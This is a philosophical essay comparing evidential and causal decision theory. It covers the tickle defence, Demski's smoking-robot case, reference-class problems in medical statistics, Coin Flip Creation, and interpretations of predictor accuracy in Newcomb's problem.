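A defender of EDT could reply that this cinema-goer lacks self-knowledge. Their inclination to go comes from a calculation that they would have made with or without a signal. If they noticed this, they would stop regarding the inclination as a sign of popcorn, and their credence would stay low. This seems right to me about the cinema-goer, but it means that the tickle defence requires the agent to arrive at independence between acts and states for the right reason. Khan finds that Huttegger's method gives no firm answer in Death in Damascus, another case without a dominant act.

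### Agents who don't know their own minds

David Lewis granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he objected that decision theory should also advise people who fall short of this. Someone may not know exactly how strong their desires are before they act, or something besides their beliefs and desires may influence what they do.

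Suppose the agent in the smoking example is 90% sure that it has the craving, and the smoking rates in the table still apply to it. Smoking is worth about −79 and abstaining about −63, so EDT recommends abstaining. EDT recommends smoking only if the agent is more than about 97% sure that it has the craving, or more than about 98% sure that it doesn't, and many people couldn't claim to know their motives that well.

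Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since few people can identify and weigh all the relevant causal hypotheses. He thinks we should compare the best version of each theory and ask separately who can apply it. Following Robert Stalnaker, he adds that people can have access to beliefs they aren't conscious of and couldn't put into words. These replies strengthen the tickle defence as a claim about ideal agents, but they don't help the person who is 90% sure, for whom EDT and CDT still recommend opposite choices.

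Isaacs and Levinstein propose changing the rule so that the agent doesn't need self-knowledge. Their *self-confident* EDT evaluates acts using the agent's credences conditional on the beliefs, desires and options it actually has, even if the agent is unsure what these are. They motivate this with the example of Jane, whose credence in rain is 1/2 but who is unsure of that. Maximizing ordinary expected utility can lead her to bet that her credence is not 1/2, and she is certain to lose that bet because her credence is 1/2.

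If we count the craving as one of the agent's desires, self-confident EDT assigns −80 to smoking and −90 to abstaining for an agent that has it, and 0 and −10 for an agent that lacks it. Smoking is better either way, so the agent can work out that it should smoke without knowing whether it has the craving. But self-confident EDT sometimes recommends acts that make no sense to the agent, such as betting its life on a fact about its own credences that it doubts. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that an agent who is unsure of its credences can't reliably follow ordinary EDT either. Their proposal meets Lewis's objection in the smoking case, but it revises EDT to do so.

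### Robots that can't introspect

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski tries to build a version of the case that the tickle defence doesn't resolve. He thinks the original is ill-posed. If everyone in the population follows EDT and therefore abstains, people with the lesion smoke no more than others, so smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion.

His agents are robots. Half are smoke-lovers, which value smoking at 10, and the rest value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to destroy every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and every robot values being destroyed at −100. Each robot uses its own utilities to calculate the value of its acts, but the part of it that holds beliefs has no access to those utilities or to the calculation. The robots also occasionally act at random, so there are always a few smokers.

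Suppose at first that robots smoke only at random. Smoking is then no evidence of being a smoke-lover, and a smoke-lover gets −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so it starts to smoke. But if all smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be nearly conclusive evidence that the hunter was coming, and they would stop. A commenter worked out that the robots settle where smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the random rate. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, and the two acts are equally good for a smoke-lover:

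V(smoke) = 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50

V(abstain) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

Smoke-lovers therefore almost always abstain and give up 10 units of utility, although abstaining doesn't protect them. Smoke-lovers that followed CDT would smoke. Demski admits that this is a bad way to design an agent, but thinks it is a realistic extrapolation of current AI systems and a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their own values.

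Another commenter replied that the same kind of ignorance can also lead CDT to the wrong choice. Suppose the robots don't mind being destroyed, and smoking makes a smoke-lover happy but later very ill. A smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking if the hunter destroys it before the illness, −90 if it survives, and 0 from abstaining. The other robots hate smoking and never do it. For a smoke-lover that follows EDT, smoking proves that it is a smoke-lover and that the hunter will come, so smoking is worth about 10. A smoke-lover that follows CDT keeps its prior credence of 0.5 that it is a smoke-lover, so it calculates the expected value of smoking as 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40. It abstains, although the hunter is certain to destroy it and smoking would have been worth 10.

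This commenter argues that the robots miscalculate expected utility, because a smoke-lover considers the possibility that it isn't one but evaluates that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. If it used the other robots' utilities for that possibility, both types would do the same calculation, and a robot's decision would not be evidence of its type. With Demski's original numbers, smoking would have an expected utility of 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining −50, so every robot would smoke.

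A third commenter defends CDT's answer with the example of a magic sword that benefits good people and torments evil ones. A good person who can't tell which they are, and who knows that most people are evil, seems right to leave it alone. They could take it safely if they noticed a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it, but the problem rules out such introspection. This defence of CDT is reasonable, but it also limits what we can conclude from Demski's case. If the robots could learn from how their calculations came out, smoke-lovers would know what they were before acting, and the tickle defence would apply. The case against EDT therefore depends on a robot that can learn about its desires from its act but not from the calculation behind it.

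### Why Newcomb's problem is harder

In the worked example, the lesion influences smoking only through the craving, so an agent that knows whether it has the craving learns nothing more about the lesion from its act. This need not hold in Newcomb's problem, where we are told that the predictor is good at foreseeing what people choose, but not how it does so. In Neal's population of two groups, the predictor knew only which group each participant belonged to, so participants who knew their own group learned nothing more about the prediction from their choice. If the predictor could also foresee what individuals within a group would do, their choices would still give them evidence about the prediction.

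An online essay, *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, argues that reflection doesn't break the link between act and gene when a forecast concerns the act itself. In its main example, a perfect predictor says that everyone who presses button A has a gene for living to 100, and that everyone who presses button B has a gene for dying at about 40. The forecast for A includes people who press it for a clever reason, so having that reason is itself a sign of the good gene, even if they think the reason, not the gene, explains the act. The same goes for any further reason behind it. The essay allows that the answer changes if the forecast doesn't cover people who reason this way. If carriers of the good gene pressed A without thinking, and only carriers of the bad gene pressed it because of evidential reasoning, then pressing it for that reason would be a sign of the bad gene.

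Huttegger accepts that his reconciliation fails if the participant believes that the predictor knows more about how they choose than they can discover by deliberating. The credences a and b then stop changing before they become equal. He adds that such a participant is in an uncomfortable position, because they must think that something other than their beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what they do. He calls this a failure to act with integrity. The position isn't irrational, as Huttegger says, and it describes most people fairly well.

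With the usual prizes, the predictor also needs to be only slightly better than chance for the defence to fail. If, among participants who share every motive that the agent can detect in itself, the predictor is right about more than 50.05% of those who take one box and more than 50.05% of those who take both, then a − b is still above 0.001 after the agent has examined its motives, and EDT recommends taking one box.

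## Whose statistics should the agent apply to itself?

In the smoking lesion case, the agent got its credences by assuming it was a typical member of a population. EDT doesn't require this assumption. Jeffrey's formula uses the agent's credences about its own case, whereas a set of records gives frequencies only for the people in it. To base its credences on such frequencies, the agent has to decide which people it resembles. The group whose frequencies it uses is its *reference class*. If the agent chooses the wrong one, EDT can recommend that a doctor withhold a drug that would help every patient.

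The choice of reference class also matters for predictions that involve no decision. Someone estimating the chance of rain tomorrow could use the share of rainy days in the whole country, in their own town, or in their own town on days that follow a storm. The usual advice is to use the narrowest class that is known to include the case and has enough data. Acts add a complication because the agent may be considering an act for different reasons than the people in the records had.

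### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same disease, half of them very sick. Doctors gave a drug to 90% of the very sick patients and 10% of the others.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sick | 900 | 450 (50%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Others | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 455 (45.5%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

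The death rate is lower with the drug in both groups, but much higher with it overall. A new patient arrives from the same population, and a doctor who knows nothing about the patient's condition has to decide whether to give the drug. If she cares only about whether the patient survives, and takes her credences from the bottom row, EDT recommends withholding the drug.

The bottom row is a weighted average of the other two. Let z be the patient's condition and a the doctor's choice:

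P(death|a) = Σ P(z|a) × P(death|a & z), summed over the conditions z

This gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.455 with the drug and 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16 without it. As in the smoking lesion case, the two averages cover different mixtures of people. To compare the two treatments on the same mix of patients, we can weight each condition by its share of the whole population:

Σ P(z) × P(death|a & z), summed over the conditions z

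This is the *adjustment formula*. It gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275 with the drug and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40 without it, so the drug is better.

EDT's formula uses P(z|a) and CDT's uses P(z), but the two formulas agree for this doctor. In EDT's formula, P(z|a) is her credence about the patient in front of her. She hasn't examined the patient, so whatever leads her to treat or not to treat has nothing to do with how sick the patient is. If she learned that she was going to give the drug, she would still be 50% confident that the patient was very sick. P(z|a) therefore equals P(z), and EDT recommends the drug. The earlier doctors' choices carried information about their patients because those doctors had examined them.

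Her choice would have to be quite informative about how sick the patient is to reverse this advice. If she thought the patient more than about 62% likely to be very sick given that she treats, and less than about 38% likely given that she doesn't, EDT would recommend withholding the drug. A doctor who has glimpsed the patient and is acting on a hunch might have such probabilities. But if she notices the hunch, she can update on it before she acts, as in the tickle defence, and the drug is better whatever her hunch is.

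The table alone isn't enough to determine which formula is right. Suppose "very sick" describes patients a week after admission, and nobody was very sick when admitted. Of the patients who took the drug, 90% became very sick, compared with 10% of those who didn't, and the drug caused the difference. The numbers in the table stay the same, but the drug now nearly triples the risk of death, and the raw rates of 0.455 and 0.16 are the right ones to use. The new doctor's credence that her patient will become very sick is 0.9 if she gives the drug and 0.1 if she doesn't, so EDT and CDT both recommend withholding it. To choose between the formulas, she has to know whether sickness led to treatment or the reverse, which looks like a question about causes.

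### The HIV treatment dispute

A 2013 online post defended EDT by arguing that its critics use the wrong reference class. People who throw away expensive things are usually rich, but someone who doesn't know their bank balance shouldn't throw away their television to get evidence that they are rich. They would be acting because of the correlation, which is not why the rich people in the statistics threw things away. The post called this mistake selection bias, because a "naive" follower of EDT treats itself as a random sample from everyone who has performed the act. It suggested that the right class was something like sufficiently similar agents who performed the act in sufficiently similar circumstances, though its author was unsure how to define it. The author later retracted the post, but one commenter still agreed with its arguments.

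A specialist in causal inference answered the post with a medical example. HIV patients who receive a combination of drugs called HAART die more often than those who don't, because doctors give it to the sickest. The critic argued that an agent following EDT would compare the two death rates and withhold a treatment that helps, and that any rule that handles the problem properly is no longer EDT.

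The full example has two doses, and chance determines who gets the first. Doctors then measure the patients' vital signs and use them, together with the record of the first dose, to decide who gets the second. We have to decide whether to give a new patient each dose. The critic gave no figures, but some invented ones show the difficulty. Say 20% of patients who got the first dose have bad vital signs, compared with 60% of those who didn't. Among patients with bad vital signs, the death rate is 40% with the second dose and 50% without it. Among those with good vital signs, it is 5% with the second dose and 10% without it. Doctors give the second dose to 90% of patients with bad vital signs and 10% of the rest.

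| Doses | Raw death rate | Weighted by everyone's vital signs | Weighted by vital signs given the first dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| First only | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Second only | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

The raw rates favor giving only the first dose, because doctors gave the second mainly to patients who were doing badly. The simple adjustment formula also fails. It makes the first dose look useless, because the first dose works by improving vital signs, and the formula gives everyone the same mix of vital signs. The right numbers are in the last column. With a₀ and a₁ for the two doses and l for the vital signs, they come from:

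Σ P(l|a₀) × P(death|a₀ & l & a₁), summed over the vital signs l

The critic's example also includes an unrecorded state of health that affects both vital signs and survival. The formula still works, because the doctors based the second dose only on the records.

The critic wanted to see how a follower of EDT could arrive at this formula. Suppose she chooses both doses before anyone measures the new patient's vital signs. Probability theory tells her that:

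P(death|a₀ & a₁) = Σ P(l|a₀ & a₁) × P(death|a₀ & l & a₁), summed over the vital signs l

In the hospital's records, the second dose is evidence about vital signs because the doctors checked them before deciding whether to give it. The agent chooses the second dose without checking, so her choice is not evidence about vital signs, and for her P(l|a₀ & a₁) equals P(l|a₀). If she also expects patients with the same doses and vital signs to die at the recorded rates, she gets the critic's formula and gives both doses. One of EDT's defenders argued similarly, pointing out that a policy chosen in advance depends only on the data, which the agent has already seen.

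### Is it still EDT?

The critic replied that this reasoning takes its key step from causal theory. The records alone don't show that the new doctor's second dose is independent of the patient's vital signs. She infers this independence from knowing how the earlier doctors decided and that she is deciding differently. EDT's textbook definition uses only probabilities, not "confounders" or "interventions". Commenters on *What's wrong with evidential decision theory* had similar complaints. One objected that EDT has no formal language for the results of interventions. Another said that most versions of EDT are underspecified, so people fill the gaps with their intuitions.

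A defender of EDT answered that nobody takes it to require counting every record regardless of relevance. If half the records were about hamsters, a doctor would leave those out, and this wouldn't make her a causal decision theorist. Another participant traced the disagreement to two ideas of what a decision theory does. On the first, it takes a description of the problem, including any data, and returns an act. EDT then needs a standard way to turn data into probabilities, and the obvious one is to count how often the outcome occurred among people who performed the act. On the second, a decision theory starts from credences the agent already has.

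Jeffrey held the second view, on which the critic is wrong that EDT tells the doctor to withhold HAART, but right that the formula for news value doesn't explain why she should give it. This weakens one argument for EDT. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* argues that EDT has an advantage because probabilistic independence is much better understood than causal independence, and quotes Bertrand Russell's wish to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. If an evidentialist needs causal ideas to choose a reference class, they still face the difficulty of understanding causation, but in setting their credences rather than in the decision rule.

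Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that this defence of EDT proves too much. More sophisticated versions of EDT imitate causal reasoning by, in effect, conditioning on confounders, as the tickle defence does. But on Vassend's view, if both sides may justify their probabilities however they like, EDT and CDT no longer differ. This seems too strong. A participant in Newcomb's problem who trusts the predictor must think the million more likely given that they take one box, whatever their reasons, and EDT and CDT still disagree about what they should do.

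Vassend also objects that EDT can't represent some ordinary causal reasoning, even if it gives the right verdict. Suppose a doctor thinks that leaving a patient alone has no influence on recovery, and that every available drug would make recovery less likely. If "no influence" means that learning of the act leaves the probability of recovery unchanged, then P(recovery|nothing) = P(recovery). But P(recovery) is the average of P(recovery|act) over everything the doctor might do, weighted by how likely she is to do it. If doing nothing gives the average, the other acts can't all be below it, unless she is already certain to do nothing. So on this reading, an act with no influence can't be uniquely best. Conditioning on confounders doesn't help, because the same arithmetic applies for each value of the confounders.

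EDT still tells this doctor to do nothing, because recovery is most likely given that act. Vassend argues that a complete theory should also capture *why* doing nothing is best. An evidentialist can answer that the doctor should compare the drugs with doing nothing, and that she doesn't need a separate notion of an act that changes nothing. That answer is enough for her to choose, but it doesn't express her reason as she would put it herself.

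### Causal structure as a pattern of evidence

In *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, Paul Christiano argues that an evidentialist doesn't need to borrow anything from CDT. Researchers in causal inference draw causes as arrows between variables, and these diagrams imply that some variables are independent given the values of others. Christiano says that, for an evidentialist, these statistical relations are all there is to causality, or at least all that matters for decisions. We can ask why the world contains them, but the answer won't affect what we should do.

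He gives two conditions under which EDT and CDT agree. First, the agent's beliefs must include all the independencies that the causal diagram implies. Second, the agent must evaluate the proposition "I make this decision after receiving these inputs", not just "I make this decision". The diagram must include the agent and the process that produces its decision. Once the agent has accounted for everything that feeds into that process, its choice provides no further evidence about anything upstream. Conditioning on the act then gives the same result as intervening to bring it about.

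Critics objected that different causal diagrams can fit the same statistics. For example, three variables can have the same correlations whether A causes B and B causes C, or C causes B and B causes A. Christiano replied that the diagrams imply different beliefs once the agent's decision is added as a variable. The agent can hold these beliefs without using the word "cause". In both stories about the hospital's table, sickness and the drug are correlated in the records. But the decision of the new doctor, who hasn't examined her patient, is independent of the patient's condition if sickness led to treatment, and not if treatment led to sickness.

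This answers the charge that EDT can't express the difference between the two stories. The doctor still can't tell from the records which story is true, because they don't include her own decision. She would need an experiment or background knowledge, but so would a follower of CDT. In the HIV challenge, the critic gave CDT the correct causal diagram and gave EDT only the frequencies. The comparison is fair only if evidentialists aren't allowed to use the diagram to work out what to expect when they act.

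Christiano's second condition has the same problem as the tickle defence. As one commenter pointed out, an agent that can't introspect on everything that feeds into its decision can't condition on all the inputs, and it isn't justified in ignoring what its choice reveals about them. A smoker with an unnoticed craving faces this problem, but the doctor doesn't, because nothing that influences her is connected with the patient.

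Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, goes further and explains causation itself in terms of evidence. On her account, taking an umbrella is a cause of Tamsin's staying dry if and only if her deciding to take it *for the sake of staying dry* is adequate grounds for believing that she will stay dry. This suggests that the reference class should be people who decided on the act in order to get the result. Someone who throws away a television in order to be rich doesn't thereby have grounds for thinking that they are rich. If Fernandes is right, an evidentialist who reasons like this isn't illicitly relying on causal notions, because evidence available in deliberation explains those notions.

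People can make the same mistake about reference classes when they use prediction markets to decide which policies to support. Traders in these markets bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy. As a commenter on Christiano's post noted, the market prices are conditional on what politicians choose, while each person using the prices is deciding what to support. If governments mostly cut taxes when they expect a recession, traders could predict lower growth given a tax cut even if tax cuts increase growth.

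### When the agent can't exempt itself

In all these examples, the agent has a reason to think the raw statistics don't apply to it, but we can also imagine cases in which it has none. Suppose a trustworthy forecaster tells the doctor that the hospital's figures hold even for doctors who don't examine their patients and reason exactly as she does. For some unexplained reason, 90% of the patients such doctors treat are very sick, compared with 10% of those they don't treat. Her credences should then match the raw rates, so EDT tells her to withhold the drug, even though any patient would have a better chance with it. One defender of evidential reasoning in the HIV exchange accepted a similar conclusion and compared the patient to the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, since the patient's state of health is already fixed but unknown to the doctor.

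Many people would take this as a reason to reject EDT. Johannes Treutlein's *Coin Flip Creation* case is meant to make the evidential answer more appealing. Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, offers you the two boxes from Newcomb's problem and tells you that it created you after tossing a coin. If the coin landed heads, Omega made you someone who would take one box in this situation, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it landed tails, Omega made you someone who would take both, and left the opaque box empty. You don't know how Omega ensured this. It might have given you a particular decision theory, or added a single rule to an otherwise ordinary brain.

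If you take one box, you are certain to find the million, and if you take both, you are certain to get only $1,000. EDT therefore recommends one box. CDT recommends both, because your choice can't affect how the coin landed. You can't escape the correlation by saying you have thought about the problem more carefully than Omega's other creations, because Omega's guarantee covers whatever thinking leads to your choice.

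A commenter objected that EDT gets no credit for the million. In an example that illustrates the objection, Omega creates six children, three after heads and three after tails, and sends one of each kind to each of three teachers. One teaches CDT, one teaches EDT, and one teaches a theory that people should choose as if they were deciding what every accurate simulation of them does. When the children face the boxes, each teacher has one pupil who takes one box and finds the million and one who takes both and gets $1,000, so no teacher's pupils do better than another's. The EDT teacher's tails pupil meant to take one box but somehow took both.

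Treutlein replied that if Omega has settled what the children will do, it may also have settled which arguments will convince them. A child made to take both boxes might find EDT unpersuasive. This removes the odd gap between what the children intend and what they do, but the teachers still make no difference to the total. Omega's creations receive an average of $500,500 each if half of them come from heads, whatever anyone teaches them. Treutlein accepts something close to this. He says EDT would be indifferent between the acts if the coin landed both ways in parallel worlds and the agent cared equally about its counterparts in all of them. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, by contrast, people who learn to take one box before the prediction can end up richer, because the predictor responds to their disposition.

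Suppose Omega's control is weaker, and only 90% of its creations choose as it designed them to. If this figure applies to you, EDT recommends one box, as it does with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. But with weaker control, a persuasive argument might change what some people do. Anyone it persuades to take both boxes gains $1,000, however the coin landed, and the 90% figure may no longer hold for people who have heard the argument. Whether EDT should still recommend one box depends on whether that figure comes from people who had heard the same arguments and knew the same facts.

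Treutlein's second version keeps the correlation perfect but changes the mechanism. Omega creates you in the same way, then simulates your decision and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. In both versions, EDT recommends taking one box, because the credences are the same, and CDT recommends taking two. Theories that give weight to simulations would probably switch from two boxes to one. Treutlein finds it odd that the best choice should change even though the link between choices and payoffs stays the same.

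It seems to me that the evidential verdict holds in the original Coin Flip Creation case, in a limited sense. If an agent believes Omega, it has no basis for any credence other than the one EDT uses, so critics can't accuse EDT of misreading the statistics. They have to argue that an agent can know exactly what its choice is evidence of and still have no reason to act on that evidence.

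## Do one-boxers and two-boxers describe Newcomb's problem in the same way?

One-boxers and two-boxers sometimes describe the problem differently. Two people who hear that the predictor is "99% accurate" may form different credences about the opaque box, and EDT may recommend one box to one of them and both boxes to the other. But one-boxers and two-boxers can also agree on all the credences and disagree only about how to use them. CDT can also recommend taking one box, if the participant thinks that their decision affects the prediction.

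### Two meanings of "99% accurate"

Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, took the predictor's accuracy to be the share of all its predictions that come true, and argued that this leaves the problem without a determinate solution. To see why, suppose that 10,000 people play, of whom 9,900 take one box and 100 take both. A predictor that always predicts one box is right 9,900 times. A more skilful predictor that correctly predicts 99% of the choices in each group is also right 9,900 times.

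| | One-boxers who find the million | Two-boxers who find the million | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts one box | 9,900 of 9,900 | 100 of 100 | 9,900 |
| Right about 99% of each group | 9,801 of 9,900 | 1 of 100 | 9,900 |

A participant who knows they face the first predictor expects to find the million whether they take one box or both. Taking one box is therefore worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000, so EDT recommends taking both. With the second predictor, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one.

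Let R₁ be the predictor's accuracy among people who take one box, and R₂ its accuracy among people who take both. The probability of the million is then R₁ given one box and 1 − R₂ given both. By Jeffrey's threshold, EDT recommends one box if the first probability is more than 0.001 higher than the second, which means R₁ + R₂ must be more than 1.001. The sum is 1 for the first predictor and 1.98 for the second. The overall accuracy also depends on how many people make each choice, which doesn't affect this threshold.

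People do read the problem in the first way. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who at first thought that one should obviously take both boxes and that almost everyone would. If so, a predictor could be about 90% accurate by predicting two boxes every time. Stalnaker later realized that he was wrong about how people choose. If he had been right, the opaque box would always have been empty, and EDT would also have recommended taking both boxes.

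Neal thinks it natural to require the same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers, because this measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each option. In a 1992 experiment, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky avoided the ambiguity by giving their 40 participants a separate figure for each group. They said a computer program had put 250 points in the opaque box for 92% of people who took only that box and 17% of people who took both. The other box held 20 points. On these figures, taking one box yields 230 points on average and taking both yields 62.5, and 65% of the participants took one box. The program didn't exist and the stakes were around a dollar, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a description of the problem than of how they would behave with a million dollars at stake.

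### Can the choice be independent of the prediction?

Wolpert and Benford argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. They describe two reasoners, Fearful and Realist. Let t be the probability that the participant takes one box, and s the probability that the predictor predicts that choice.

Fearful thinks that the predictor's skill fixes the probability of each prediction given each choice, and that the participant can set t, the probability of taking one box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about either choice, the expected payoff is 900,000t + 101,000(1 − t). This is highest when t = 1, so Fearful takes one box.

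Realist thinks the participant can set t, the probability of taking only one box, independently of the prediction, and that the predictor sets s, the probability of predicting that choice. The expected payoff is then 1,000,000s + 1,000(1 − t). This is highest when t = 0, whatever s is, so Realist takes both boxes.

These assumptions conflict. If the choice is independent of the prediction, the predictor predicts one box with the same probability, s, for one-boxers and two-boxers. So it is right about one-boxers with probability s and about two-boxers with probability 1 − s. Fearful needs both probabilities to be 0.9, which would make s both 0.9 and 0.1. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above one half.

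There is an exception if the participant is certain to take one box or certain to take both, because the probability of a prediction given the other choice is then undefined. But Realist's assumption that the predictor can set s freely also fails in that case. If the predictor is 90% accurate, s has to be 0.9 for a participant who is certain to take one box and 0.1 for one who is certain to take both. A participant who could choose only between these two certainties would do better with one box.

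A later version, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), generalizes the result. Each player chooses a set of probability distributions over the choice and the prediction. In an ordinary game, any combination of the players' choices leaves exactly one distribution that belongs to every set. In an "over-played" game, some combinations leave none, so the players can't be choosing independently. Newcomb's problem is over-played if we grant both Fearful's and Realist's assumptions. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the paradox comes from a careless statement of the problem, and that we can resolve it without saying anything about causation.

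Neal replies that Realist's version drops the feature that defines Newcomb's problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. He adds that a two-boxer doesn't need to drop it. The prediction can depend on the choice probabilistically without depending on it causally, and CDT is about causal dependence. Suppose that both sides accept 90% accuracy, and that the participant thinks they are equally likely to make either choice:

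| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.05 | 0.45 |

EDT compares the rows. The box is full with probability 0.9 given the first row (taking one box) and 0.1 given the second (taking both), so taking one box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. CDT uses the column totals, which are 0.5 each, so the expected values are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. Taking both would still come out $1,000 ahead with any other column totals.

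So Wolpert and Benford are right that nobody can consistently accept both assumptions. Their result refutes two-boxers who say the choice carries no information about the prediction, but not those who accept the table above and deny that this information is a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

### A predictor that could exist

Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because people argue about the problem without picturing how the predictor works. He describes a predictor that needs no future technology and sorts participants into categories using ordinary facts, such as birthplace, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. For each category, the predictor needs the category's share of the population and the fraction of its members who would take one box.

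The predictor can't find this fraction by asking people, since they might not do what they say they would. Neal's predictor therefore has to lie. It tells a sample of people that it already predicts choices with a certain accuracy, fakes the evidence for this, and records what they do. If the data don't allow predictions that good, it tries again with a lower figure, until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. Later participants can then have good evidence for a true belief about its accuracy.

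Suppose 5% of people in a larger category, which contains 80% of the population, would take one box, as would 55% of people in a smaller category, which contains the remaining 20%. If the predictor predicts the more common choice in each category, it is correct for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can make these figures equal by predicting one box for everybody in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of people in the larger one. It is then correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

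A participant who knows all of this, but not their own category, should think the million is 77% likely if they take one box and 23% likely if they take both. EDT therefore recommends one box, for an expected $770,000 rather than $231,000. Learning their category reverses the recommendation, as in Neal's population of two groups. For a member of the larger category, the million is 13.9% likely whatever they do, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. People usually know their height and place of birth, but they could easily not know their category if it depended on brain volume or a gene.

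Participants can sometimes work out the prediction from less than this. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can infer that the opaque box is empty. The story is meant to mock her for taking both, but EDT also advises her to take both. Neal then imagines that she has just started her degree, after a career in military intelligence, and has never heard what other students think. Her choice could now be evidence of what they would do, unless she thinks her unusual background makes her a poor guide to them.

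Participants who know their category but not how its other members choose can still learn from their own choice, because it is a sample of one. Neal calculates what their credence that the prediction is correct should be when the predictor is 70% accurate. If there are two equally large categories, and the participant starts with the same beliefs about both, this credence stays at 0.7. If the categories contain 80% and 20% of the population, and the participant has no idea how common one-boxing is in either, it is about 0.72 for members of the larger category and 0.63 for the smaller.

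Facts that only the participant knows can have a similar effect. A participant who developed a headache while deliberating, or thought of a clever new argument for taking both boxes, might wonder how accurate the predictor is for people like that. In one of Neal's examples, a participant with a trait that 20% of people share should be only 56% confident that the prediction is correct.

These participants don't quite satisfy Neal's condition that nothing they know should shift this credence away from the predictor's overall accuracy. But EDT can recommend one box even when the condition fails badly. In the most lopsided example he tabulates, a participant should be 76.9% confident that the prediction is correct if they take one box and 28.7% confident if they take both. These figures add up to 1.056, which is still above 1.001. If participants know how likely the predictor was to predict one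 box for their category, the two figures add up to exactly 1, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

### One prediction for everybody

In Neal's *impersonal* variant, the predictor makes the same prediction for all participants. It fills the opaque box if most of the population would take one box, and leaves it empty if most would take both. Participants learn that the proportion of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, but not which. Say R is 0.8. A participant who thinks the two possibilities equally likely, and considers themselves typical, can use Bayes' theorem:

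P(full|one box) = (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The same calculation gives 0.2 if they take both. EDT therefore recommends one box ($800,000 against $201,000), and CDT recommends both.

If the majority takes one box, this predictor does the same thing as the first predictor in the table of 10,000 people. The participants differ only in what they know. If they know that 99% of people take one box, their own choice is no evidence about the prediction, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. If they know that 99% of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is, their own choice is strong evidence of what the others do, and EDT recommends taking one box.

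One-boxers point out that they end up richer than two-boxers. Neal observes that here the two-boxers in each population end up $1,000 richer, because everyone in a population finds the same thing in the opaque box. But one-boxers can be richer on average if we combine populations. If in half the populations four-fifths of the people take one box, and in the other half one-fifth do, the average one-boxer gets $800,000 and the average two-boxer gets $201,000. Neal thinks that this shouldn't influence participants, since they can't choose which population they belong to. An evidentialist would answer that participants don't know which population they belong to, and that their choice is evidence about it.

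Neal thinks that the Prisoner's Dilemma and voting resemble the impersonal variant more than they resemble the standard problem. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Sue are embezzlers. Each has arranged a $1,000,000 payment to the other, and can either leave it in place or replace it with $1,000 for herself. Alice's choice is evidence about Sue's because it is evidence about how people like them choose, but it is weaker evidence if Alice already knows a lot about such people. If her knowledge is equivalent to having watched 1,000 such people choose, with half choosing each option, her own choice shifts her credence about Sue by less than 0.0005 in either direction, which is too little for EDT to recommend leaving the payment in place.

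The voting example makes EDT look worse. A selfish voter supports the liberal candidate. She is tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and also conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She thinks her decision whether to vote is a sign of what other conscientious people will do, but not of what anyone else will do. Since most conscientious people support the other candidate, voting would be bad news, and EDT recommends that she stay at home. This seems a bizarre reason not to vote, but the recommendation depends on whose decisions she thinks hers is a sign of. If she thought it was a sign of what other liberals would do, and the burden of voting were small enough, EDT would recommend that she vote.

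### The argument from common causes

Neal's argument for taking both boxes starts from the smoking lesion case, in which he thinks everyone agrees that one should smoke. He first changes the case so that the lesion influences which decision rule people follow, instead of what they want. He then moves to the impersonal variant, and then to the standard problem with a statistical predictor. In each case, some background factor influences both the participant's choice and either the outcome or the predictor's data. In a town of Norwegian and Italian settlers, for example, this factor might be their religion or the books they read as children. Neal says that if participants knew what these factors were and how they worked, they would see that they should take both boxes. He concludes that, since this is true whatever the factors are, participants should also take both boxes when they don't know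 them.

Ahmed rejects the last step in a similar argument. Participants' choice is a sign of what is in the box only until they learn about the influences. EDT can therefore recommend different acts before and after they learn, and anyone who assumes that the difference is irrelevant is assuming that EDT is wrong. Evidentialists who accept the tickle defence also have a reason to reject Neal's first change. Smokers can notice a craving before they act, but they may not know which decision rule they will follow until they have decided.

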